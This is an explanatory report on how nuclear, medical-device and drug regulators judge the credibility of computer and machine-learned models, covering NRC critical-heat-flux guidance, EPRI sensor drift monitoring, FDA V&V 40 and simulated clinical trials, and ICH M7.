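Uneven heating is another difficulty, because real fuel rods give off different amounts of heat along their length, while the training tubes were heated evenly. Two channels can have the same length and the same conditions at one point even though the water boiled differently below it, and a network given only those inputs must make the same prediction for both. Engineers have used correction factors for uneven heating since the 1960s. NRC reviewers also want the errors checked separately for each heating pattern, because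 the errors have often differed between patterns. The September study included some unevenly heated bundles, but most of its cases were evenly heated. *Data Collection with Non-Uniform Axial Power* (2025) describes the gathering of more measurements under uneven heating for the benchmark's second phase.

The comparison with older methods is also too easy to support a licensing decision. The lookup table and the W-3 and Bowring formulas are general-purpose, whereas a vendor would normally use a formula fitted to its own fuel. The bundle database dates from 1982 and includes 3×3 and 4×4 bundles, which are too small by the NRC guide's standards. The results make tube-trained networks a promising starting point for a bundle model, but nobody has yet shown that they beat the formulas vendors use.

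### One set of axioms for every model

Joshua Kaizer, the NRC guide's first author, thinks the same principles should apply to learned and physics-based models. Kaizer also chairs VVUQ 70, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' subcommittee on AI, which is developing a framework for judging learned models that predict physical quantities.

Engineers have fitted models to data for over a century, as Kaizer notes in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, so it isn't obvious why machine learning should need separate principles. Kaizer considers a physics-based model a special case of a data-driven one, in which people know more than the current data show. Most existing frameworks list errors that experienced reviewers have seen, and may miss new kinds. Kaizer proposes starting from axioms, statements that must be true of any credible model, and asking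 whether a developer can reasonably demonstrate each one.

Kaizer's related proposal, *Developing a Universal Error Assessment Framework for Modeling and Simulation*, calls for a "complete set" of errors, meaning that anyone who knew every error in the set exactly could correct the simulation to match reality. Kaizer accepts that learned and physics-based models have different errors, so a common framework would not require the same checklist for both. A consensus statement on learned predictors in medicine takes the opposite view.

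The results on critical heat flux mostly support Kaizer. NRC staff wrote their guide for conventional formulas, but nearly all of it applies unchanged to a network. The guide calls for representative data, separate validation and a search for regions where predictions are unsafe, and the bundle studies suggest that a network needs all three. The Bowring formula's errors show that traditional formulas shouldn't be trusted automatically either. The NRC also has practical reasons to extend the approach, since Kaizer reports that the existing framework made reviews more consistent and substantially shorter.

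The weak point is the model's behavior between data points. Under the NRC guide, a model may predict across a small gap if there are measurements all around it, and reviewers judge the density of the data by comparison with models approved earlier. Those were mostly formulas with relatively few constants, so their predictions can't vary much between two measurements. The predictions of a network with more parameters than data points can vary a lot there, and the benchmark entries did disagree in such gaps. The same principle of adequate coverage should therefore require denser data for such a network than for a formula with few constants.

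Knowledge of physics can also justify a model where there are no data. For example, the guide describes formulas built to predict a critical heat flux of zero when the water stops flowing. The true value is well above zero, so the prediction is safe even without measurements. A developer could build the same rule into a network, but ordinary training would not guarantee it. This fits Kaizer's idea of physics as extra information, provided that developers who leave the physics out have to supply data in its place.

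### No vendor application so far

Framatome entered learned models in the OECD benchmark, and Westinghouse helped supply the benchmark's reference network, but neither company appears to have asked the NRC to approve a learned model for predicting critical heat flux. There is no public sign that any other fuel vendor has done so, so there is apparently no NRC decision to serve as a precedent.

Vendors probably have little reason to adopt learned models quickly, because they already have approved formulas and need bundle tests for a new fuel design whichever model they use. A learned model would have to reduce the limit enough to justify the cost of a new review. A hybrid that corrects a vendor's own approved formula would probably be the easiest to justify, with bundle tests of the same fuel held back for validation. The NRC could review it with its existing guide, and the vendor could use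 the approved formula alone in any conditions where the network's correction proved unreliable.

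## Learned models in place of sensor calibration at nuclear plants

NRC staff cite one earlier decision as a precedent for machine learning. In July 2000, the agency accepted in principle that operators could use data-fitted models to decide which safety sensors needed calibration. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, had proposed this. EPRI's *On-Line Monitoring Technical Specification Instruments* (2002) includes the NRC's full evaluation as an appendix.

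A reactor usually has two to four sensors for each quantity its protection system relies on, such as coolant pressure. If the pressure passes a setpoint, the system shuts the reactor down. A sensor that has drifted could delay the shutdown, so technicians check every sensor at each refuelling, typically every 18 to 24 months. They feed each one known inputs across its range and adjust it if the output is off.

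Most calibration checks on nuclear plant sensors find nothing to correct. In 2006 the NRC published *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (NUREG/CR-6895), by J. W. Hines and R. Seibert of the University of Tennessee. It reports that plants calibrated 50 to 150 instrument channels at $900 to $2,000 each, and that fewer than 5% of the channels needed maintenance. The work also exposes technicians to radiation, and they sometimes put a healthy sensor out of adjustment.

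### How a model detects drift

EPRI described two ways to find drifting sensors while the reactor is running. The simpler one averages the readings from sensors that measure the same quantity, excluding outliers, and checks whether any sensor has moved away from the average.

The other, the Multivariate State Estimation Technique (MSET), is a learned model from Argonne National Laboratory. Engineers train it on records from a period when all the sensors were working properly. It stores representative snapshots, each a list of every sensor's reading at one moment. In use, it compares the current readings with those snapshots to estimate what each sensor should show. If the coolant pressure really falls, related readings change too, and the estimate follows them. If only one sensor drifts, its estimate stays roughly the same while its reading moves away. Neural networks can do the same job.

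A learned model can combine different kinds of measurement, such as pressures, flows and temperatures, so it may detect when all the pressure sensors drift together. Averaging the pressure sensors cannot reveal this shared drift.

### How large a gap is acceptable

The calculation that fixes a setpoint already allows for some sensor error. EPRI takes the part of that allowance that calibration would check and reduces it to account for the weaknesses of monitoring:

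limit = √[(A + B + D)² − M² − P²]

A is the accuracy of the sensor's calibration, B the accuracy of the test equipment, D the drift expected between calibrations, and M the model's uncertainty. P is an allowance made because a sensor in a running plant can be observed at only one point in its range, and the setpoint is usually at a different point.

In EPRI's illustrative example, A is 0.5, B is 0.2, D is 1.0, and M and P are both 0.25, which can be read as percentages of the sensor's range. The limit is then

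√(1.7² − 0.25² − 0.25²) ≈ 1.66%

EPRI also sets a lower limit of 1.4%. Suppose a pressure sensor has a range of 800 pounds per square inch (psi), the model predicts 2,235 psi and the sensor reads 2,247 psi. The gap of 12 psi is 1.5% of the range, which is above the lower limit, so technicians would calibrate the sensor at the next refuelling. If the gap exceeded 1.66%, the operator would have to declare the sensor inoperable immediately.

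With a poorer model (M = 1.0), the upper limit falls to 1.35% and the same sensor is already inoperable. The frequency of checks also matters, because a sensor that passes one check can drift before the next. For a plant that refuels every 18 months and checks the gaps every three months, Hines and Seibert would count only 15/18 of the expected drift. That lowers the limit in the example to 1.49%, which the sensor also exceeds.

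Because the uncertainties are subtracted as squares, M and P together lower the limit by only 0.04 percentage points, to 1.66%, whereas plain subtraction would have lowered it to 1.2%. Squaring is appropriate for independent random errors, which seldom all fall in the same direction. But if a sensor's estimated error is at the 1.66% limit and the model is wrong by its full 0.25% in the unfavourable direction, the true error is 1.91%, more than the 1.7% in the setpoint calculation. At the lower limit of 1.4%, the same model error would give a true error of 1.65%, just within the 1.7%.

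### The NRC's conditions

NRC staff objected that monitoring does not cover a sensor's full range, that it compares the sensor with an estimate instead of a known input, that its accuracy is not traceable to national standards, and that technicians would inspect the sensors less often. EPRI replied that the method should be judged as a whole. The staff eventually agreed that although each check would be less accurate than a calibration, checking every three months would give more assurance over a whole fuel cycle (the time between refuellings) than one calibration at the end.

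An EPRI study of about 6,700 past calibrations at 18 plants provided part of the support. It found that drift was random and that sensors measuring the same quantity did not tend to drift together. The study also supplied values for P, which are higher for sensors that operate near the bottom of their range. For a drift limit of 0.5%, EPRI's later analysis gives a P of 0.75% at the bottom of the range and 0.32% at the top.

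The staff attached 14 requirements, which an operator must address, where they apply, when it asks to calibrate less often.

| No. | Requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put bounds on every uncertainty in the estimate and show that the method's weaknesses have an insignificant effect on safety | Treating the model's estimate as the true value |
| 2 | Normally exclude sensors that always read near the top or bottom of their range | A dead sensor that looks healthy because it reads zero, as expected |
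| 3 | Distinguish sensor drift from real changes in the plant, and allow for noise and time lags | False alarms, and drift hidden by changing conditions |
| 4 | For sensor types outside EPRI's study, work out P from their own records or show that they perform at least as well | Borrowing statistics from different equipment |
| 5, 9 | Calculate all limits consistently with the plant's setpoints and safety analysis | Undermining the accident calculations |
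| 6, 7 | Show with 95/95 confidence that a sensor left in service has drifted no more than the setpoint calculation assumes | Accepting a sensor that would act too late |
| 8 | Write the "inoperable" limit into the plant's technical specifications, which are part of its licence | Loosening the limit without NRC approval |
| 10 | Keep several layers of defence against sensor failure | Failures that monitoring cannot detect |
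| 11 | Isolate the monitoring equipment from the safety circuits | A computer fault that disables a safety sensor |
| 12, 13 | Apply nuclear quality assurance, and control changes to the software and algorithm | Programming errors and unrecorded changes |
| 14 | Test all functions with simulated signals of known accuracy before first use and before each scheduled check | Relying on a program that no longer works properly |

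EPRI disagreed with the eighth requirement and wanted to put the limit in a plant procedure, which an operator can generally change more easily than its licence.

EPRI's proposal already required technicians to keep calibrating some sensors by hand. At each refuelling, they must calibrate at least one sensor from every group that measures the same quantity, as well as any that the model has flagged. They take the sensors in turn, so a group of four takes four fuel cycles, and no sensor may go more than eight years without calibration. These calibrations guard against a whole group drifting together and keep a link to national measurement standards. Engineers can also use them to test the model regularly, by comparing its assessment of each sensor with the calibration result.

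### Few plants asked to calibrate less

By 2005 seven American plants were using monitoring software of this kind, according to Hines and Seibert. At Palo Verde in Arizona it had detected a failed temperature sensor and a failing pump seal. A plant that runs the software must still calibrate its sensors on the old schedule until the NRC amends the plant's licence. V.C. Summer in South Carolina planned to apply for an amendment. Palo Verde's owner had not decided whether one was worth the cost.

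A rough calculation shows why an operator might hesitate to apply for a licence amendment. EPRI lists 67 suitable channels at a typical four-loop Westinghouse plant, and technicians would still have to calibrate at least 23 of them each cycle. Skipping the other 44 would save about $40,000 to $88,000 per cycle at the prices Hines and Seibert give. The operator would have to pay for the licence application, quality-assured software and quarterly tests out of that saving. Shorter refuellings and lower radiation doses would add to the benefit, but a plant could get early warning of failing equipment without amending its licence.

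In 2004 a dispute over intellectual property led one of the main suppliers, Expert Microsystems, to replace MSET with another algorithm. Plants mostly used such techniques only when they had a particular problem, which a trade-press article in Nuclear Engineering International attributes to poor contact between researchers and utilities and to utilities' worries about regulators.

The operator of Britain's Sizewell B went further, using monitoring supplied by Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS) to choose which sensors to check. According to an EPRI report in the NRC's files, the company aimed to do this for nearly 2,500 transmitters, the devices that convert a pressure into an electrical signal. *The Sizewell B experience*, in Nuclear Engineering International, advises others to work out what uncertainty the method adds and quantify it to the regulator's satisfaction.

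### A later review without a learned model

AMS submitted its method to the NRC in July 2020. The method compares each transmitter's reading with the average of its group, so it involves no learned model. NRC staff found in the *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that operators could use the method in place of calibration at fixed intervals if they addressed five plant-specific points. The draft covers only pressure, level and flow transmitters.

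The program's safeguards resemble those of 2000. Technicians still calibrate at least one transmitter in each group by a deadline, which AMS calls a backstop, but the deadline depends on how that group has performed. The program also collects data during reactor startup and shutdown, when readings move through more of their range, which partly answers the objection about checking only a single point.

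At Sizewell B, technicians calibrated transmitters by hand while the monitoring was running, which allowed a direct comparison. The two methods agreed in 81.8% of cases. In 17.7%, monitoring flagged a transmitter that needed no adjustment, and in 0.5% it missed one that did. Most disagreements would therefore have led only to an unnecessary calibration. But the 0.5% is a share of all transmitters, most of which needed no adjustment. If one in ten needed it, as AMS reports for plants in general, monitoring would have missed about one in 20 of the faulty transmitters.

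Westinghouse's *Instrument Monitoring Methods and Best Practices* (2025) argues that learned models can do better than averages. It compares one model with four kinds of average, using data from a steam generator in which one of four water-level transmitters drifted. The faulty transmitter happened to drift towards the simple average, so it appeared to become more accurate. The learned model's prediction stayed accurate and exposed the drift. The example shows a real weakness of simple averages, but it is a single event chosen by a vendor. Westinghouse also withheld much of the comparison as proprietary, so outsiders can't tell how the learned model compared with the better averages, which correct for each instrument's usual offset.

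### Guidance topic by topic

In 2023 plants were still using AI only for purposes unrelated to safety, according to Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023), in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The NRC meanwhile hired the Southwest Research Institute to look for places where its rules and guidance might not fit AI. The institute identified 71 regulatory guides with possible gaps, in eight categories:

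- manual actions that a guide takes for granted
- special computations
- test programmes before and during start-up that may omit AI
- habitability when a plant runs autonomously
- periodic testing, monitoring and reporting
- software for critical applications
- support for radiation safety
- training and human factors

The category closest to safety evidence is special computations, which could presumably include learned predictions of when fuel overheats. The institute recommended guidance on testing and documenting AI computations and predictions, and on data quality, rare events and fail-safe design. It found that existing AI standards from professional societies do not readily fill the gaps.

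An NRC working group then considered nine ways to respond. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, September 2025) reports that the group favoured guidance, from an internal desk guide for staff to a general regulatory guide on AI. The least preferred options included writing new rules, revising the guides one by one, relying on industry standards and changing nothing. Each part of the agency would choose the form of guidance that suited its subject, starting with topics where AI was already likely to affect regulated work, such as on-line monitoring.

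This approach lets the NRC begin with uses it understands, but developers in other areas may have to wait. Dennis acknowledged that, without guidance, neither applicants nor reviewers can easily tell whether an application is complete, and recommended early meetings and shared drafts.

In the same presentation, Dennis cited the 2000 evaluation and NUREG/CR-6895 as earlier evaluations of machine learning that "inform the process and requirements for modern AI use cases". They do inform the requirements, but the NRC did not evaluate a learned model in 2000. Its staff reviewed only the concept of monitoring, endorsed neither algorithm and left the choice to the user. More than two years later, Argonne was still working on the uncertainty analysis for the version of MSET that EPRI was using. Hines and Seibert wrote that estimating this uncertainty was much more complicated than EPRI had suggested,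 and the NRC stated that it was not endorsing any of the methods by publishing their review.

The models in that decision were also used for an easier task than replacing a test. Each prediction is checked against a reading from a real sensor, and the worst direct result of an error is a late calibration. A model that predicts when fuel will overheat can't be checked this way in an operating reactor. The NRC could reasonably apply the requirements it set in 2000 to such a model, but it could not cite the decision as proof that the model's predictions are good enough.

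### The American, British and Canadian principles

In September 2024 the US NRC, Britain's ONR and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) jointly published a set of principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The principles are neither requirements nor guidance. The regulators intend to harmonise their approaches where feasible, but each may make its own assessment of a use that another has accepted.

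They sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how independently the system acts, without claiming to quantify the risk. Even a system with no obvious safety role can affect safety. In their example, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine, the turbine trips more often, and each trip may force the reactor's protection system to act.

The regulators also want designers to use the simplest technology possible and not to depend on any single layer of defence. The 2000 decision fits the principle of layered defence well, since it kept redundant sensors, routine checks by operators and some hand calibration. The simplicity principle favours averaging sensor readings wherever that works, so an operator would need a reason to choose a learned model, such as the risk of a whole group of sensors drifting together.

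A model that monitors safety sensors would probably count as a system with serious consequences but little independence, because engineers can check its output before acting on it. For such systems, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC call for a robust process to verify the output. Verification is straightforward when the model flags a sensor, because a technician then calibrates it. The more dangerous error is to miss a sensor that has drifted. Unless another check catches the drift, nobody has a reason to examine that sensor until its next scheduled manual calibration, which under the 2000 terms could be eight years after the last one.

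## Computer models as evidence for medical devices

Medical device makers have been submitting simulations to the FDA for many years, for example to show that a metal implant will not crack under repeated loading. According to the FDA's guidance *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation in medical device submissions* (2023), they often gave no clear reason to trust the model. The guidance explains how a maker can argue that a model is credible, meaning that its predictions can be trusted for a particular use. It is not binding and leaves the choice of tests to the maker.

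The FDA's guidance extends V&V 40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018. The main rule in both is that a model needs more evidence as model risk rises. V&V 40 assumes that engineers will check a model against a laboratory test. The FDA also allows comparisons with data from animals, individual patients or whole populations.

### One blood pump at two levels of risk

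Blood pumps illustrate the scheme well because similar pumps run for very different lengths of time. During bypass surgery, a pump outside the body does the heart's work for up to several hours, while an implanted pump may support a failing heart for years. If a pump shears the blood too strongly, red blood cells rupture (hemolysis). Goodin and Taskin (2026) explain in *Establishing the Credibility of Computational Models of Blood Pumps* that engineers usually predict this damage from the simulated shear stress and how long the blood is exposed to it. Morrison, Hariharan and colleagues (2019) applied V&V 40 to one pump model in two contexts of use to show how the demands change with the risk.

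A company that simulates a pump for both purposes first states the question of interest, which must be about the device or the patient, not the model. In a webinar on the guidance, the FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan (2024) gave "Is the device safe?" as an example of a question that is too broad. A better question is whether the pump keeps hemolysis within clinically accepted rates at all the flows a patient will need.

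The company then describes the context of use. For the bypass pump, the simulation only finds the operating conditions likely to damage the most blood, and technicians run blood through a real pump under those conditions. For the implanted pump, the company has changed the shape of the impeller (the spinning part) and wants to use the simulation instead of new blood tests.

The company next assesses model risk, which combines the model's influence relative to other evidence with the consequence of a wrong answer for the patient, including how likely harm is. The bypass simulation has little influence because the blood tests provide the deciding evidence, and the patient is exposed for only a few hours, so the company might rate the risk as low. For the implanted pump, both influence and consequence are high.

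A good track record doesn't lower this rating. At the 2024 webinar, a listener asked whether the step assesses the model's robustness, and FDA staff replied that it concerns what happens if the decision is wrong. The track record is considered later, as part of the evidence.

The company now chooses that evidence. The FDA lists eight categories and recommends that a submission cover errors in the code, numerical error and the model's ability to reproduce real behaviour. For each piece of evidence, the company draws up a scale of rigour and picks a level to suit the risk. The FDA's example for test samples has three levels: one sample, several samples but too few for statistics, and enough for statistics. V&V 40 offers 23 such factors. The company's goals might include these:

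| Goal | Bypass pump, low risk | Implanted pump, high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical error | Refine the mesh at one operating point | Refine it at several, especially in narrow gaps |
| Pumps tested | One | Enough for statistics |
| Test conditions | The usual operating point | 1 to 7 litres per minute, at pressures of 30 to 150 mmHg |
| Measurements | Pressure and flow | Pressure, flow and actual blood damage |
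| Uncertain inputs | Vary the most important ones | Estimate their combined effect on predicted damage |
| Accuracy | Good enough to find the worst conditions | Error small compared with the distance to the limit |

The company wants to avoid testing the new impeller, so the blood-damage measurements for the implanted pump would have to come from the old one. The company therefore also has to show that those measurements are relevant to the new shape. V&V 40 calls this relevance applicability. Aircraft makers face the same difficulty when they call a design a derivative.

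Before gathering the planned evidence, the company explains why it would be enough, and the FDA recommends asking the agency to comment on the plan. This is probably the most valuable step for a regulator, because a company can't easily relax a goal the regulator has already seen.

The company then carries out the plan and judges whether the evidence it obtained is adequate. Suppose the model misses its accuracy goal in both cases. For the bypass pump, the company could argue that the simulation still found the worst conditions, and test some neighbouring ones as a precaution. For the implanted pump, it would probably have to go back to blood tests. The last step is a report on the model's credibility, separate from the simulation results.

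### How much error is acceptable

Neither V&V 40 nor the guidance turns all this into a score, and FDA staff conceded at the webinar that the justification can be somewhat subjective. The agency has since published a more exact rule for some cases in *A “Threshold based” Approach to Determining an Acceptance Criterion for Model Validation* (2025). Under this rule, the acceptable difference between simulation and experiment depends on how close both are to a safety threshold.

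If red blood cells start to rupture at a shear stress of 150 pascals, for example, an error of 10 pascals hardly matters when the model predicts 60, but it uses up most of the 12-pascal margin when the model predicts 138. The rule needs a clearly defined threshold, and even for blood a single number is a simplification, because the damage also depends on how long the cells are exposed.

The FDA also has two benchmark devices for checking flow simulations, a nozzle and a simple blood pump. Ponnaluri, Hariharan and colleagues describe in *Comparison of Interlaboratory Computational Simulations of Flow and Blood Damage* how outside groups submitted blind predictions for both, which could then be compared with experiments from several laboratories.

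### Virtual diabetes patients in place of animals

The best-known case of a regulator accepting simulated patients predates V&V 40. In January 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova (UVA/Padova) as a substitute for animal trials of algorithms that control insulin pumps. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. In an automated system, a sensor measures their glucose every few minutes and an algorithm decides how much insulin the pump should deliver. Too much insulin can kill, so developers had normally tested an algorithm on animals before trying it on people.

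The simulator is a mechanistic model, which means that its equations describe known processes in the body. In simplified form, one of them is

change in blood glucose = glucose from meals + glucose from the liver − glucose used by the body − glucose lost in urine

Insulin reduces the amount of glucose the liver releases and increases the amount the body uses, after a delay. The 2008 version of the model has 13 differential equations and 26 free parameters, according to Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues (2024), in *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*.

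The simulator's developers created 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) by drawing their parameters from a joint distribution, which accounts for how the parameters vary together. Independent draws could have produced combinations that no real person has. To test an algorithm, its developer connects it to models of the sensor and pump and runs it on the virtual patients, including in situations that would be dangerous to create in real patients.

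The simulator replaced only the animal tests. Researchers still had to try each algorithm on people, at first under close supervision in hospital. In the FDA's later terms, the model had a large influence on the decision to start a human trial, but the supervision limited the consequences of an error. Animal tests were also a weak alternative to the simulator, because animals don't respond to meals and insulin exactly as people do.

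The model had weaknesses. Much of the original data came from people without diabetes, and the developers adjusted the parameters to represent patients. In a 2013 update, they improved how it simulated low blood glucose, the most immediate danger from too much insulin. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that virtual patients commonly vary less than real ones. They suggest that a group with a realistic average but too little variation may be suitable for planning a trial, though not for replacing one.

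### A simulated breast-imaging trial

The FDA's own researchers simulated a whole trial in a project called VICTRE (Virtual Imaging Clinical Trial for Regulatory Evaluation). The trial compared ordinary digital mammography with tomosynthesis, a breast X-ray technique that builds a three-dimensional image. Human trials of this kind are difficult because they expose women to radiation.

The team generated 2,986 virtual patients with a range of breast sizes and densities and inserted lesions into them. A physics program then simulated X-rays passing through each breast to produce both kinds of image. A mathematical model, instead of a radiologist, judged whether small regions cut from the images contained a lesion.

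The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the reader gives a randomly chosen image with a lesion a higher score than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In 2018 the VICTRE team reported an average gain of 0.059 for tomosynthesis, and compared the results with an earlier trial that used real patients and radiologists:

| Change in AUC with tomosynthesis (standard error) | Simulated trial | Human trial |
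|---|---|---|
| Masses | +0.090 (0.008) | +0.065 (0.017) |
| Calcifications | +0.027 (0.004) | −0.047 (0.032) |

The team considered the results consistent, since tomosynthesis helped more with masses than with calcifications (small calcium deposits) in both trials. The trials agree well on masses, but for calcifications the simulation showed a small gain and the human trial a loss. The human figure is uncertain, but the two differ by about 2.3 standard errors, which would be fairly unlikely by chance alone. A regulator who had only the simulation would have concluded that tomosynthesis was better for both kinds of lesion.

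The simulated reader also had an easier task than a radiologist, who has to search images of the whole breast. As with reactor codes, errors in the parts of a simulated trial can cancel each other out, so Pathmanathan and colleagues want researchers to validate the parts as well as the final result.

VICTRE did not replace any of the evidence for an approval. The FDA had allowed tomosynthesis since 2011, and a trial with more than 100,000 patients was under way to compare the two methods. The project shows that a simulated trial can give results close to those of a real one for a device whose physics is well understood, at least when the researchers already have a real trial for comparison.

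### Where simulation carries most of the weight

Some safety tests would be unethical to run on people. A metal implant can absorb radio waves from an MRI scanner and burn the surrounding tissue, and a pacemaker's wires can lie in many positions. Engineers therefore calculate the heating in 15 virtual bodies, each with more than 300 tissues, based on scans of 12 people. They validate the implant model by measuring a real implant in a tank of saline gel, and rely largely on earlier studies to validate the body models. This method is established, but the laws of electromagnetism support it, and engineers can measure the most important new component directly.

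A simulation can also reduce the number of patients in a trial without replacing the trial. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe a statistical method in which virtual patients count for more when the simulation agrees with the real results. In a simplified version for a device's failure rate,

estimate = (x + n₀p) / (n + n₀)

where x is the number of failures among n real patients, p is the failure rate in the simulation and n₀ is the number of real patients that the simulation counts as. With 4 failures in 200 patients, the trial alone gives 2%. If the simulation predicts 3% and counts as 100 patients, the estimate is 7/300, or 2.3%. If the simulation disagrees too much with the trial, n₀ falls to zero and the virtual patients no longer count. The method also penalises a simulation more for predicting too few failures than too many.

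At the webinar, someone asked whether a company could get a class III device, the highest-risk category, approved on simulation alone if a clinical trial was impractical. FDA staff answered that this was possible in theory but "a hard road to travel", because both influence and consequence would be at or near their maximum. They thought combining clinical data with simulation was more realistic.

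### Why the guidance leaves out learned models

The FDA's guidance covers models built from physical or biological equations but excludes standalone machine-learning and statistical models. Pathmanathan and colleagues say this is because the two kinds need different methods of evaluation. Much of the guidance concerns code verification and numerical error, and the usual checks for these don't work on a network trained only on data.

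Companies can still submit a learned model despite the exclusion, but they have no agreed way to argue for it. The guidance partly covers hybrids, which combine physics with a learned model. FDA staff advise companies to separate the two parts as far as possible, apply the guidance to the physics and discuss the learned part with the agency early. They also count a network trained on the results of a physics simulation as a hybrid, so the guidance would help companies assess the simulation but not the network's errors.

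In practice, physics-based and fitted models are hard to separate. A simulated trial built mainly on physics often needs a fitted statistical model for its last and most important step, turning a physical quantity, such as the stress in a wire, into a medical outcome, such as a complication. Pathmanathan and colleagues expect this step to be one of the hardest to validate because the right data are scarce.

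### The consensus statement on learned predictors

Specialists in medical simulation have debated whether the same kind of assessment could cover machine-learned models. *Consensus statement on the credibility assessment of machine learning predictors* (Aldieri, Babarenda Gamage and colleagues, 2025) reports that 35 members of an online community of 747 experts largely agreed that it could. The paper announces 12 statements but contains only ten.

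Aldieri and colleagues' central distinction is between explicit and implicit causal knowledge. The laws of physics are explicit, because someone proposed them as hypotheses and others repeatedly tried and failed to refute them. A training set may also contain causal knowledge implicitly, but a learned model picks up only correlations. They say developers can gain confidence that a correlation reflects a cause only by testing it extensively on new data.

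Their assessment has seven steps. A developer:

1. defines the use and the largest acceptable error
2. decides where the true values will come from
3. measures the prediction error
4. identifies its sources
5. estimates how much each source contributes
6. checks that each part of the error is distributed as expected
7. looks for biases that could appear in routine use

The true values must come from measurements at least ten times as accurate as the error limit. Aldieri and colleagues think that mechanistic and learned models have similar sources of error, so most of the steps are the same for both. Joshua Kaizer of the NRC wants common axioms for both kinds of model but expects their errors to differ.

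The consensus statement distinguishes between mechanistic and learned models at the last step. With a mechanistic model, established science should show which inputs matter. A learned model may omit an important input because that input hardly varied in the training data. The beam network described earlier has this fault. Every beam in its records carried the same load, so the network could not learn that a heavier load makes a beam sag more.

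Aldieri and colleagues offer two remedies. Developers can first ask for approval only for cases like those already tested, then widen the use as they collect more varied data. They can also add a safety layer, a program that compares each new patient with the people in the training and test data and withholds its prediction or gives a warning if the patient is too different. The safety layer has to check more than the model's own inputs. One that recorded load, for example, would have detected a heavier beam. If a developer can measure 20 quantities and the model uses five, the developer should record all 20 for everyone.

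Viceconti, Lanubile and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extending Credibility Assessment of In Silico Medicine Predictors to Machine Learning Predictors* that tests of a learned model establish its credibility only for the conditions tested, so regulators should make approval conditional on periodic retesting. They would let a developer start with a modest amount of data and a narrow use.

### The hip-fracture example

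Viceconti and colleagues illustrate their method with a surrogate for a simulation of hip fractures. The simulation uses a CT scan to calculate the strain in a thigh bone when a person falls sideways. In experiments on cadaver bones, its typical error was 7% of the highest measured strain. The surrogate, a tree-based model, predicts the simulation's results from the shape and density of the bone, the angle of the fall and the rate of bone loss.

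The surrogate's typical error was 194 microstrain (millionths of the bone's length) on a randomly chosen 20% of the data. Its largest error was 1,282, just below the acceptance limit of 1,300. Viceconti and colleagues count this as a pass, but the surrogate might well have failed on a bigger test set, because adding cases can only raise the largest error or leave it unchanged.

The errors also tended to change with strain, which suggests a bias at high strains, where fractures occur. Viceconti and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's assumption that bone deforms in proportion to the load, which becomes less accurate at high strain. That can't explain the trend, because they compared the surrogate with the simulation, not with real bone.

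The example also avoids the problem that most worries Viceconti and colleagues, because a surrogate's developer knows every input that matters (the simulation uses no others) and can run the simulation across the whole range of inputs. The developer of a model trained on hospital records has neither advantage. Using the simulation as the reference also conflicts with the consensus statement, which accepts only measurements as true values. Viceconti and colleagues say they did so for simplicity.

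### Objections to the consensus

The best argument against treating learned models separately comes from Viceconti and colleagues, who concede that mechanistic models in medicine can rarely rule out an unknown bias either, because most of them ignore large parts of the body's workings. FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program* lists a related problem, that many established models have never been rigorously evaluated. On this argument, the two kinds of model differ only in degree, and a poorly understood mechanistic model may need retesting as much as a learned one.

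Aldieri and colleagues' definition of credibility is also too demanding. It requires that the error never exceed the limit anywhere in the model's permitted range. They distinguish this from reliability, which is the probability of an unacceptable error. A finite number of tests can only support a statement about probability, unless something else is known about how the model behaves between the tests. They accept that true credibility would take infinitely many experiments. The 95/95 criterion used for reactors is less demanding and easier to check.

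The statement also doesn't solve the problem of missing inputs, because it assumes that developers can observe every quantity that matters, even if they don't know which ones those are. A safety layer can't react to something nobody recorded, such as an undiagnosed illness.

Retesting after approval suits software that doctors use every day, because new patients keep providing data and the developer can correct or withdraw the program. It works less well when a model's predictions are used as evidence about a device. If a learned model wrongly predicts that an implant's wire will last 20 years, retesting may reveal the error only after surgeons have placed the implant in thousands of patients. A regulator could still require the maker to compare predicted and actual failures, but would need stronger evidence or a wide safety margin before approving the device.

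### No FDA guidance yet on learned models as device evidence

The FDA does not appear to have issued guidance on standalone machine-learning models used as evidence for devices. In May 2026, its page on the credibility programme still stated that the 2023 guidance does not apply to them, and named no other guidance that does. At the webinar, FDA staff said they hoped to issue more specific advice on hybrids in future. The agency's guidance on AI in medical devices mainly concerns machine-learned software inside the product.

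A company that wants to replace a device test with a learned model must therefore agree on an approach with the agency case by case. The grading by influence and consequence would work unchanged for such a model, and the FDA adopted it in a 2025 draft on AI for drugs. But there is no agreed set of tests for the model itself, especially for inputs its training data do not cover.

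## Learned predictions accepted in drug regulation

Drug regulators have gone further than device regulators in accepting learned models. Since 2014 they have let manufacturers use computer predictions in place of a laboratory test to decide whether an impurity may damage DNA. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), and later the FDA, accepted an AI system that helps score liver biopsies in drug trials.

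### Predicting which impurities damage DNA

Chemists make most drugs in several steps using reactive chemicals, and traces of these remain in the finished product. A few can react with DNA and cause mutations that lead to cancer. Laboratories check for this with the Ames test, which uses bacteria that have lost the ability to make a nutrient they need. The bacteria can grow only if a new mutation restores that ability, so an unusually large number of colonies suggests that the chemical causes mutations.

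One drug can have dozens of possible impurities, and a company would have to make or isolate each one to test it. Through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), regulators and drug companies agreed on an alternative in the M7 guideline, adopted in 2014. EMA's *ICH M7(R2) Guideline on assessment and control of DNA reactive (mutagenic) impurities* (2023) is the current European version.

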